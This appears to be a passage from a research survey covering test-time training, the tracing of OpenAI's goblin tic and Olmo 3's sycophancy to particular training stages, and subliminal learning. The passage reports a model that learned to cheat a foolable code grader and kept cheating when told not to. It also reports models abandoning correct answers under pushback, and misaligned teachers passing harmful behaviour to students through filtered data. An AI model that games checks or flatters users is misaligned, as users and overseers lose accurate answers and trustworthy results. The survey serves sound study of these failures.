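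qTTT trains on random passages, most of which have nothing to do with the question. EASE-TTT first finds the four passages that best help the model predict the question's words. It then trains the query matrices to put 60% of the attention on those passages, while the model still answers from the full document. This added 0.5 to 1.9 points to qTTT's averages. On three tasks with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, qTTT took 6.7 seconds per question in total and EASE-TTT took 9.1.

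### Fast weights

Another approach stores information from the document in fast weights, which change as the model reads. In-Place TTT, an earlier method, updates the last matrix in some of the model's feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. The model reads the document in chunks, and each chunk adds a small change to these matrices that affects how the model processes the next chunk.

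TTT-NTP, the method that Ouyang, Cai and Hu propose, changes what the matrix learns to produce. At each token, the target is based on the layer's own internal state at the next token, so the change follows the model's usual task of predicting what comes next. The model first needs some continued pretraining, on 0.1 to 2 billion tokens, to learn to use such changes. When a query arrives, the program finds the change ΔW to the matrix W that makes this quantity as small as possible:

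||Y − (W + ΔW)X||² + λ||ΔW||²

X holds the matrix's inputs at each position in the prompt, Y holds the targets, and the second term discourages large changes. This problem has an exact solution, so the program needs no gradient steps at this stage. It uses at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt. It then applies a scaled version of ΔW in six or seven layers, answers the question, and restores the original weights.

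The researchers tested two models on 215 multiple-choice questions from LongBench-v2, after shortening each document to 32,000 tokens.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.6 | 26.5 |
| qTTT | 26.5 | 25.1 |
| Continued pretraining only | 29.3 | 27.4 |
| In-Place TTT | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| TTT-NTP | 31.2 | 30.2 |

TTT-NTP raised Llama's score by 5.6 points, but continued pretraining alone raised it by 3.7. The 1.9-point difference equals four questions, and the original models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The results on RULER are stronger. TTT-NTP improved the scores of all four models tested, by 2.9 to 4.1 points, while continued pretraining alone lowered the scores of three. The researchers do not report how much time the method adds.

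Fast weights can also store the wrong information. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Select-TTT*, tested In-Place TTT on 500 questions about long chat histories. It raised Llama's accuracy only from 33.4% to 33.6% and lowered Qwen3-4B's from 27.2% to 25.4%. When they used the answer key to strengthen the weight changes from relevant chunks of the history, Llama reached 37.8%. Strengthening the changes from irrelevant chunks lowered it to 29.6%. Their own method, which needs no answer key, estimates each chunk's relevance from the probability that the model's state gives to the question's words. It brought Llama to 37.4% and Qwen to 28.8%, with little extra computing.

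### TTT-Discover: hundreds of dollars on one problem

At the other extreme, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a full run of reinforcement learning on a single problem. The method, TTT-Discover, trains a LoRA adapter for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In each of 50 steps, the model makes 512 attempts, most of them starting from an earlier solution. When choosing these starting points, the program favours solutions that have led to good results and gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried. After 25,600 attempts, it keeps the best solution, and the trained model is no longer needed.

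Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but here only the best attempt matters. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt a weight that rises steeply with its reward:

weight = exp(β × reward) / average of exp(β × reward)

An attempt's advantage is its weight minus 1, before a KL penalty is applied. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2. Subtracting the average reward, as Olmo 3's training did, gives advantages of −1, 0, 0 and +1. With β = 2, the new formula gives −0.94, −0.58, −0.58 and +2.10, so training discourages the two middling attempts and strongly favours the best.

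| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap, a mathematical bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| Running time of a program on an Nvidia A100 chip | 4,531 µs | none | 2,198 µs |
| The same task on an H100 | 1,371 µs | none | 1,161 µs |
| Past AtCoder programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
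| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | none | 0.71 |

These were records when the paper appeared in January 2026. Some margins are tiny, such as 65 points in the programming contest, but the program for the A100 ran about twice as fast as the best human entry. The method needs a problem that a program can score on a continuous scale, so that a slightly better attempt gets a slightly better score.

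A run costs about $500, or 2 cents per attempt, on Tinker, a commercial training service. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a follow-up from October, avoids the cost of training a large model by training only a small one. The small model suggests broad changes, and a larger model with fixed weights turns them into solutions.

### When one answer has to cover the cost

With N = 1 in the cost formula, an adaptation for a single query is worth paying for only if

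rise in the chance of a right answer × value of a right answer > cost of the adaptation

QueST raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points. If it cost five cents per query, as in the earlier invented example, a right answer would have to be worth at least 78 cents for the method to break even. Right answers to many legal or engineering questions are worth that much, but few casual questions meet that threshold.

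Spending $500 on TTT-Discover can be worthwhile because people may use the answer many times. The new H100 program takes 15% less time than the old one. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, work that took the old program an hour costs 31 cents less with the new one, so the savings cover the $500 after about 1,600 hours of such work. A company that runs the program constantly on 1,000 chips would recover the money in under two hours.

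### Reusing an adaptation

Adaptation takes less compute per query if several queries can share the result. qTTT trains on the document alone, so a program could keep the adapted weights and use them for ten questions about the same contract. EASE-TTT and Select-TTT depend on the question, so they would have to adapt the model again for each one.

*Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) trains a model to make this choice. For each query, the model can answer directly, train a new LoRA adapter by one of five methods, load an adapter from an earlier query, or set the query aside until it has enough similar ones to train on together. The model learned first from examples and then through reinforcement learning, where the reward was the improvement over a direct answer.

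With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct answers to 176 test questions rose from 25.6% to 51.0%. Using one method for every question was much less effective, with the best of three reaching 33.5%. Another raised accuracy on questions about short passages by 43 percentage points but lowered it on mathematics by 37. Across three runs, the trained model corrected 141 answers that would otherwise have been wrong and got 7 wrong that would otherwise have been right. It reused an existing adapter for 100 answers, which helped in 61 cases and did harm in one.

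However, the researchers deliberately chose questions that mostly benefit from such training, so the gain on ordinary queries would be smaller. The choice of method was also less reliable with other models. Qwen2.5-14B improved overall but got worse at medical questions, and Llama-3.1-8B got worse at mathematics and code.

Penalizing the model for computing made it more selective. With the largest penalty, it answered 40% of queries directly, up from 12%, and used 36% less computing for adaptation. Moderate penalties reduced that computing by about 30% and also raised accuracy, so the model had been training adapters that did not help.

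### What products use

Products already use system prompts, retrieved documents, prompt caching and adjustable reasoning. Test-time training was still mainly a research method in late 2026. Except for those in TTT-Discover, the experiments described here used models with at most 14 billion parameters. A company can pay for a run like TTT-Discover's today, but it would be a separate project rather than a feature of a chat service.

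Speed is one obstacle, since several seconds of training is a long wait before a short answer. Some methods also can't reuse computation across queries. QueST's adapter changes the matrices that produce keys and values, so the keys and values stored for a company's system prompt no longer match the model. qTTT and TTT-NTP avoid this by keeping the stored keys and values.

### Testing a model that changes in use

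Developers run safety tests on a model before release. If the model then trains on each query, it answers with weights slightly different from those that passed the tests. A new prompt can also change the model's behaviour, but it leaves the weights unchanged, and a tester can read it.

There are some reasons to expect the difference to be small. QueST takes only a few gradient steps and then resets the model. TTT-NTP limits the change to 10% of a matrix's size. Ouyang, Cai and Hu found that average scores on general knowledge and common sense changed by at most about a point. But they ran those tests on the model after continued pretraining, so the results are weak evidence about the changes made for each query.

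A small change in method can also do great damage. When the same researchers left out the step that balances common and rare patterns in the prompt, Llama's RULER score fell from 55.8 to 12.6. A slight increase in a model's willingness to accept false claims would be harder to notice than a drop that large. Song and colleagues warn that QueST can reinforce mistakes when a question rests on a false premise. A hostile document could also become training material, which would give its author some influence over the model's weights as well as the prompt.

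None of these results show whether adapted models still refuse dangerous requests or admit uncertainty, so how much the gap matters for safety is unknown. For methods that reset the weights, a developer could narrow the gap by running safety tests with the adaptation switched on, including on hostile inputs. This is harder for a system like Agentic-TTT, which keeps its adapters, because its behaviour depends on the earlier queries and their order. An adapter trained on one person's material could also later affect the answers someone else gets.

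## Two unwanted habits traced to their training stage

Developers usually notice an odd habit only in the finished model, when any of several training stages could have caused it. In two cases from 2026, researchers traced the habit to the stage that caused it. OpenAI's GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins, and Olmo 3 abandoned correct answers when a user objected.

### A reward for playful language

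After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar in conversation, and the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for the check to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the increases did not look alarming at the time.

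The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. This time OpenAI found it concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Selecting it added a system prompt that included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

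A prompt that asks for playfulness could explain some of this, but the word had also become more frequent from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected training. It had used reinforcement learning to teach the Nerdy personality, rewarding responses that suited it. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score the responses with either word higher, which nobody had intended.

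### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training. In an invented example, goblin mentions might rise from one to three per 100 responses with the prompt, and from one to three per 10,000 without it. The model uses the same weights in both cases, so a gradient step that makes a word more probable after one prompt can also make it more probable after others.

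OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could then have strengthened the habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses that word more often in its rollouts.
4. The developer reuses some of those rollouts as examples for SFT.
5. SFT makes the word more probable again, so the next rollouts contain more of it.

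The fourth step is common practice, and DeepSeek used it for R1. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

Training a model on its own responses should not by itself make a word more common. If 1% of the responses mention goblins and the model trains on a random sample of them, its rate should stay at about 1%. But if responses with goblins are twice as likely as others to be selected for training, the odds of a goblin double in each round, and the rate rises from 1% to 24% after five rounds.

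Reuse can also carry a habit from one setting to another. If a developer trains a model on responses written under the Nerdy prompt but leaves out the prompt, the model learns to write that way for everyone. OpenAI does not explain how it selected the reused responses or whether it kept their prompts, so it is unclear how much of the spread happened this way.

### Four repairs

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of the creatures fell. The withdrawal took effect quickly because it needed no training, but it left the weights unchanged. It could remove at most the two-thirds of goblin mentions that came from Nerdy responses. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had the personality.

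OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures. That stops later reinforcement learning from strengthening the habit in the same way, but a new model could still pick it up from old responses in its SFT data. The company therefore filtered creature words out of its training data, which breaks the loop at the fourth step. The filter catches only words that someone has identified, so it would miss any new catchphrase that the same playful style produced. Filtering also takes some judgement, since most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

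Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, and GPT-5.5 was on sale about seven weeks later, by 24 April, when The Decoder (2026) reported its prices.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt that Codex sends to the model. The instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes in full, forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". It appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. A developer can add such a line to a finished model's prompt in minutes, but it works only in products that include it. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins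 again.

Instructions do not reliably override training, either. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming problems, using a grader that the model could fool. It learned to cheat in about half of its answers. When a new prompt told it not to cheat, it still did so 54% of the time.

### How strong the evidence is

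OpenAI has a good but circumstantial case that the Nerdy reward drove the habit. Mentions of goblins were concentrated where the reward applied, the reward gave them higher scores, and they became more frequent during the training that used it. OpenAI does not report the decisive experiment, which would be to repeat the training without the reward and count the goblins. It also does not say how many datasets it checked or how large the scoring advantage was. Those figures matter because a reward unrelated to creatures would still have scored them slightly higher in about half the datasets.

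The evidence for the last two steps of the loop is weaker. The goblins in GPT-5.5's SFT data could have spread the habit, but OpenAI does not show that they did. OpenAI presumably trained GPT-5.5 with both the faulty reward and the unfiltered data, so the model's behaviour does not show whether one or both caused the habit.

Zhao and colleagues tested part of the explanation under controlled conditions. They had a model write responses under the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, with an added instruction to mention goblins, and then used the responses for SFT on small open models. After training only under a persona prompt, a model mentioned goblins in 63.8% of its responses under that prompt and 0.4% under others. But when a model first learned the habit with no system prompt, the rate under other prompts reached 46.4%, and further training under the persona raised it to 68.0%.

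A habit learned under one persona can therefore stay confined to that persona, but it spreads easily once the model's ordinary responses also show it. This fits OpenAI's loop, because reused responses could have put goblins into the model's ordinary style, and further Nerdy training would then have strengthened the habit everywhere. However, the experiment used SFT, while the leak OpenAI first measured happened during reinforcement learning.

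The same researchers tried to prevent such habits with a KL penalty that keeps the model's responses without a system prompt close to what they were before training. They tested it on goblin training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", from which the habit normally spreads widely. With Qwen3-4B, the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. In the programming experiment, a similar penalty reduced cheating to 0.2% or less and kept most of the improvement in accuracy. Unlike a word filter, the penalty can be used without knowing in advance which habit to look for.

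### Olmo 3: giving up correct answers

An unneeded mention of a goblin does little harm, but training a model's manner can also make it less accurate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers tuned five models to sound warmer. Error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models affirmed more false beliefs.

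A model is sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation is that people rate agreeable answers more highly, so preference tuning rewards agreement. Olmo 3's preference data was mostly built without human judgements, yet preference tuning still made the model more sycophantic on one test.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy in the 7B Instruct version after each stage of post-training. After the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, the user objected in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer. All 49 models in the study could answer the 1,000 questions correctly at first,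 so the questions were fairly easy.

The researchers also tried six objections that named a particular wrong option. The table includes Tülu 3 8B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, for comparison.

| Model and type of objection | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, no alternative named | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Olmo 3, wrong option named | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
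| Tülu 3, no alternative named | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Tülu 3, wrong option named | 71.4% | 61.2% | 65.7% |

DPO more than doubled Olmo 3's rate in the first row, and the rate stayed high through RLVR, which did not target the habit. The second row shows that the habit was partly present before DPO. After SFT, the model already gave in almost every time a user suggested a specific wrong answer, and DPO extended this to users who merely objected.

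The test required the model to reply with a single letter, so the model could not defend its answer. Several of the objections were orders to correct a mistake, so the test may partly measure obedience.

### Which preference data caused it

Olmo 3's DPO data had two main parts of about 125,000 pairs each. The delta-learning pairs matched responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B, while the GPT-judged pairs used responses from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with each part alone. The sycophancy rate was 21.1% with the GPT-judged pairs and 38.1% with the delta-learning pairs, the latter being higher than the rate with the full dataset.

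They then looked for sycophancy in the data and found almost none, and on its face the data discouraged it. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of about 260,000. A model scored every pair for agreement with the user, which was slightly less common in the preferred responses (5.9%) than in the rejected ones (6.4%). When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false belief, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time.

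The explanation that Blank and colleagues propose starts from what DPO learns when each side of every pair has a single author. Suppose teacher C writes all the preferred responses and teacher R all the rejected ones. Given two responses, y_1 and y_2, one from each teacher, the chance that C wrote y_1 is

p_C(y_1) p_R(y_2) / [p_C(y_1) p_R(y_2) + p_R(y_1) p_C(y_2)]

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each teacher gives to a response. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward

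r(y) = log(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

The reward that best explains the preferences therefore measures how much more likely C is than R to write a response, whether or not the difference is related to quality.

On the same sycophancy test, the 32B Qwen model switched to a wrong answer 13.6% of the time and the 0.6B model 0.6%. The training pairs contain no exchanges in which a model switches its answer this way, so the student must generalise from subtler differences in other text. Blank and colleagues' evidence for this is that the student's behaviour changes with the choice of teachers. They do not show how the student generalises.

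### Swapping the teachers

They regenerated the delta-learning responses with models from three families and trained 15 new students. Each started from the same SFT model, with its rate of 12.5%. These are four of the pairs in both orders, with each teacher's own sycophancy rate in brackets:

| Preferred responses from | Rejected responses from | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
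| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

The first student became almost three times as sycophantic as the teacher whose responses it was trained to prefer. The Llama 3.1 8B teacher was far more sycophantic than Qwen3 32B, but its student was less sycophantic, because the teacher whose responses it was trained to reject was also sycophantic. Both results suggest that the student learns from the difference between its two teachers. Across all pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio of their sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation among students.

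Larger models are often more sycophantic, so the teachers' size could be the real cause. The OLMo 2 rows are evidence against this, because preferring the smaller, more sycophantic model's responses still raised the student's rate. But in the last two rows, preferring Qwen3 14B's responses doubled the student's rate, even though Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B. Some other difference between strong and weak models seems to matter too.

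The Tülu 3 results show that the preference data affects sycophancy more than the student model does. Tülu 3's original preference data contained responses from a pool of models, judged by a GPT model, and the student's sycophancy fell during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO raised the sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 27.0%.

Six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected responses showed the same effect as DPO, with rates between 32% and 45%. SFT on the preferred responses alone gave 21.3%, so imitation accounts for part of the increase and the contrast with rejected responses for the rest.

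### Why filtering failed

Blank and colleagues tried to remove sycophancy by deleting the pairs responsible. To find them, they compared each pair with the change in the model's internal activity between SFT and DPO. In earlier work, deleting the 30,000 pairs this method ranked highest had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but here deleting 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy.

The habit appears to come from a weak signal spread across most of the data. The student's rate was 14.3% with 10,000 random delta-learning pairs and rose steadily to 31.1% with 75,000. The released DPO model has about the same rate as the 75,000-pair student, though it was trained on more than three times as many pairs, so a developer would have to delete most of the dataset to reduce the habit noticeably.

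They suggest choosing teachers with similar sycophancy rates, or in practice having a judge select responses from a large pool of models. The lower rate from GPT-judged pairs supports using a judge, though 21.1% is still well above the starting point. Relying on judged pairs alone would also make the model somewhat less capable, since the Olmo 3 team got its best test scores by combining both kinds of pairs. Matching the teachers' rates looks less reliable, because Qwen3 14B and 4B have similar rates and still produced a student at 24.5%. Reversing the original teachers removes the sycophancy but also damages the model. Its accuracy on the full set of exam questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because its answers became too long for the grading program.

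### Was preference tuning to blame?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the same Olmo 3 model on three other measures of sycophancy and reached a different conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*.

| Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers after rebuttals | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
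| Social sycophancy, such as undue validation | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

The model was already highly sycophantic before DPO, which added only two to four points on each measure. The largest later increase, 11.7 points on opinions, came from RLVR.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The rebuttals in the first row escalated to include arguments and citations, which probably makes them more like objections that name a wrong answer. Blank and colleagues also found that the SFT model gave way to those objections almost every time. DPO may have a large effect only when users object without giving a reason or an alternative. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three model families they studied, a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy was stronger on average in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. This fits the idea of a faint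 signal spread through the preference data.

Tracing sycophancy to SFT does not rule out a role for preference tuning, because other companies' preference-tuned models wrote much of the SFT data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. If it matters, sycophancy spreads much as the goblin habit may have. One model acquires it through preference tuning, and the next learns it from that model's text during SFT.

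### What the two habits have in common

Both habits began in a narrow part of training and then appeared in situations that training had not covered. OpenAI rewarded one personality, and mentions of goblins appeared in ordinary conversations. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 mainly on single answers, and the model became more likely to back down in a second turn. Later training did not penalise either habit, so both persisted.

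The two habits differ in how easily a developer can find them. The word "goblin" is easy to search for, so OpenAI could count its uses, compare rewards and filter data. Sycophancy has no such marker, and the training stage it seems to come from depends on how the developer tests for it. A developer who tested only with objections that name a wrong answer would have seen no increase in sycophancy at the DPO stage.

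Blank and colleagues could retrain Olmo 3 with different teachers because the Allen Institute had published its data and a checkpoint from each stage. Outsiders cannot do the same for GPT-5, so they have to rely on OpenAI's account of what it found.

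## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through unrelated data

OpenAI could filter goblins out of its training data because the word appeared in the text. But a model can also acquire a trait from text that shows no visible sign of it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper in April 2026.

### The owl experiment

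The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers turn an ordinary model into a teacher, usually with a system prompt that tells it to love owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of random numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. A student, which starts as a copy of the original model without the prompt, goes through SFT on the lists that remain.

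The student then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, against about 12% without the owl teacher's numbers, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Both teacher and student were OpenAI GPT-4.1 models.

As a control, Cloud and colleagues trained a second student on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt, to separate the effect of the trait from the effect of training on numbers. They also trained a student with a different base from the teacher's, using numbers from GPT-4.1 to train a Qwen model. The preference did not transfer, as *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each answer also eliminated the effect.

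Traits also passed through computer code and written solutions to simple math problems. In the most worrying version, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. Its students also gave harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない*.

### Why a shared starting point matters

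Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains this. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the data is about.

The core of the argument is short. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's training then changes its weights by a small amount d. Give both models the same input, and let J be the matrix of slopes that describes how each output changes with each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jd. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with step size η, its weights change by

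student's change = η JᵀJd

The dot product of this change with d shows whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction:

d · (student's change) = η ||Jd||²

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative, and to this approximation it is positive whenever the two models' outputs differ. If d came from a gradient step that strengthened a fondness for owls, the student's step strengthens that fondness too, and the input affects only how much.

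A toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how this works. Its trait score is w₁ + w₂, and it has an unrelated output, 2w₁ + w₂. The teacher and student both start with weights of 0. Training on the trait moves the teacher's weights to 0.1 each, so its unrelated output becomes 0.3. The student is then trained to match that 0.3. One gradient step of size 0.1 changes its weights to 0.06 and 0.03, which raises its trait score from 0 to 0.09, even though its training never used the trait score.

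Suppose the student has a different base, in which the unrelated output is w₁ − 2w₂. The same kind of step toward 0.3 changes its weights to 0.03 and −0.06, and the trait score falls to −0.03. In a real network, the starting weights determine how each weight affects the outputs, so there is no particular reason to expect a student with another base to move in the teacher's direction.

The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, that the teacher changes only slightly, and that the student takes a single small step. It doesn't guarantee that later steps keep the same direction, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) emphasises. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs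 with no meaning. They trained the teacher on real digits, using only the ten digit outputs. They trained the student, from the same starting weights, to copy only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

The student still recognised 55% of real digits on average, against 10% for guessing. Its gradient steps pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition in 78% of cases. When Kitkana and Arora removed only that component from each step, the student copied the three outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

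### A direction in the model's internal activity

The theorem shows that some transfer should happen, but it doesn't predict which traits will transfer strongly. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an account that does. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push it towards some behaviour. They calculated the teacher's vector as

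v = average over prompts of (activity with the owl prompt − activity with a neutral prompt)

When the researchers kept the teacher's prompt but removed v from its activity while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait. When they dropped the prompt and added v instead, the students acquired it. Training also shifted the student's activity in a direction close to v, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait.

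The account also predicts which preferences students will fail to learn. Across 16 animals, Qwen2.5-7B's students mostly learned the preferences that adding v could induce directly in the model. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding v had no effect and the students did not learn the preference. Different models represent the same concept by different directions, which would explain why training one model on numbers written by another transfers little of the trait.

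### Replications and the dispute over LoRA

Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but it varies widely. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) report the clearest replication in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They used open models because they no longer had access to OpenAI's tuning service for the GPT-4 models. They trained each student on 10,000 filtered answers.

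Experiments with Qwen2.5-7B confirmed the general result for animals and showed a stronger effect for politicians. A student whose teacher favored Trump gave his name in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B for every trait. Even in Qwen, students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Lists of chess moves passed on traits less effectively than lists of numbers.

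The training also damaged the Qwen students' ability to answer questions about animals. Only about half of their answers were valid, down from 99%, so a test that counts mentions of an animal may partly reflect this damage.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect depends on training with a LoRA adapter. In their tests it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt.

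Calling the effect an "artifact" now looks too strong. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) chose the best step size for each rank and found that transfer weakened as the rank rose, rather than peaking at middling ranks. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights took far more data to pass on the preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also obtained the effect in a small model when they trained all its weights.

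Feng and colleagues propose that any constraint on how the student can change may favour a simple solution, such as adopting the teacher's preference, over learning thousands of small regularities in the numbers. Penalties that kept the student's weights small, or close to their starting values, strengthened the transfer, as did a larger β in DPO, which holds a model closer to its reference. A developer might use these same settings to prevent side effects, and a KL penalty did contain the goblin habit in small models.

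### When teacher and student have different bases

Tang and colleagues tested how much the teacher and student must have in common for a trait to pass between them. They used small models with 160 million parameters, which other researchers had pretrained several times, varying the random starting weights or the order of the training data. They counted a run as a success if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

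| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Typical rise in the animal's probability, successful runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base is therefore not strictly necessary, but without one the effect on number lists is usually slight. Part of the transfer may come simply from how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random, keeping only the teacher's frequencies, 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer remained in these models. In a second model family, OLMo, only 5% to 36% remained.

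Transfer between different models is much stronger when the teacher answers ordinary requests. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that favourable views of a country, a religion or a politician passed between models from different companies through answers that no longer mentioned the subject, especially answers to open-ended prompts. Feng and colleagues review later work that found subtle traces of the preference in these answers, and people and models could often spot the traces by reading them. Some of this transfer may therefore be ordinary learning from faint hints. It is still a problem, because none of the data filters that Draganov and colleagues tried stopped it consistently.

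### From owls to harmful advice

According to Nature Asia, one limitation of the original study is that it used simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees. Later experiments have used more serious traits.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teachers misaligned by training them on harmful medical or sports responses. Teachers and students all started from Llama 3.1 8B, and the students trained on harmless prompts. The researchers compared SFT on the teacher's text with two kinds of distillation: matching the teacher's full probabilities on that text, and on-policy distillation. For the broad prompts, they filtered the teacher's text to remove remaining signs of misalignment. The table gives the share of the students' answers that were coherent but misaligned.

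| Training method | Broad prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The teachers averaged 83.3% and the original model 6.7%. In a separate test with Qwen3-14B, the researchers also deleted any misaligned answers the student wrote during on-policy distillation and trained it on the rest. This removed 15% to 20% of the student's text but did not reduce the final misalignment. The harmful influence in this method comes from the teacher's scores, so filtering the text does not remove it.

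The kind of prompt matters because a mathematics solution leaves little room for the teacher model's attitudes to show. Across thousands of requests for advice, the teacher can consistently favor one kind of sensible answer over another.

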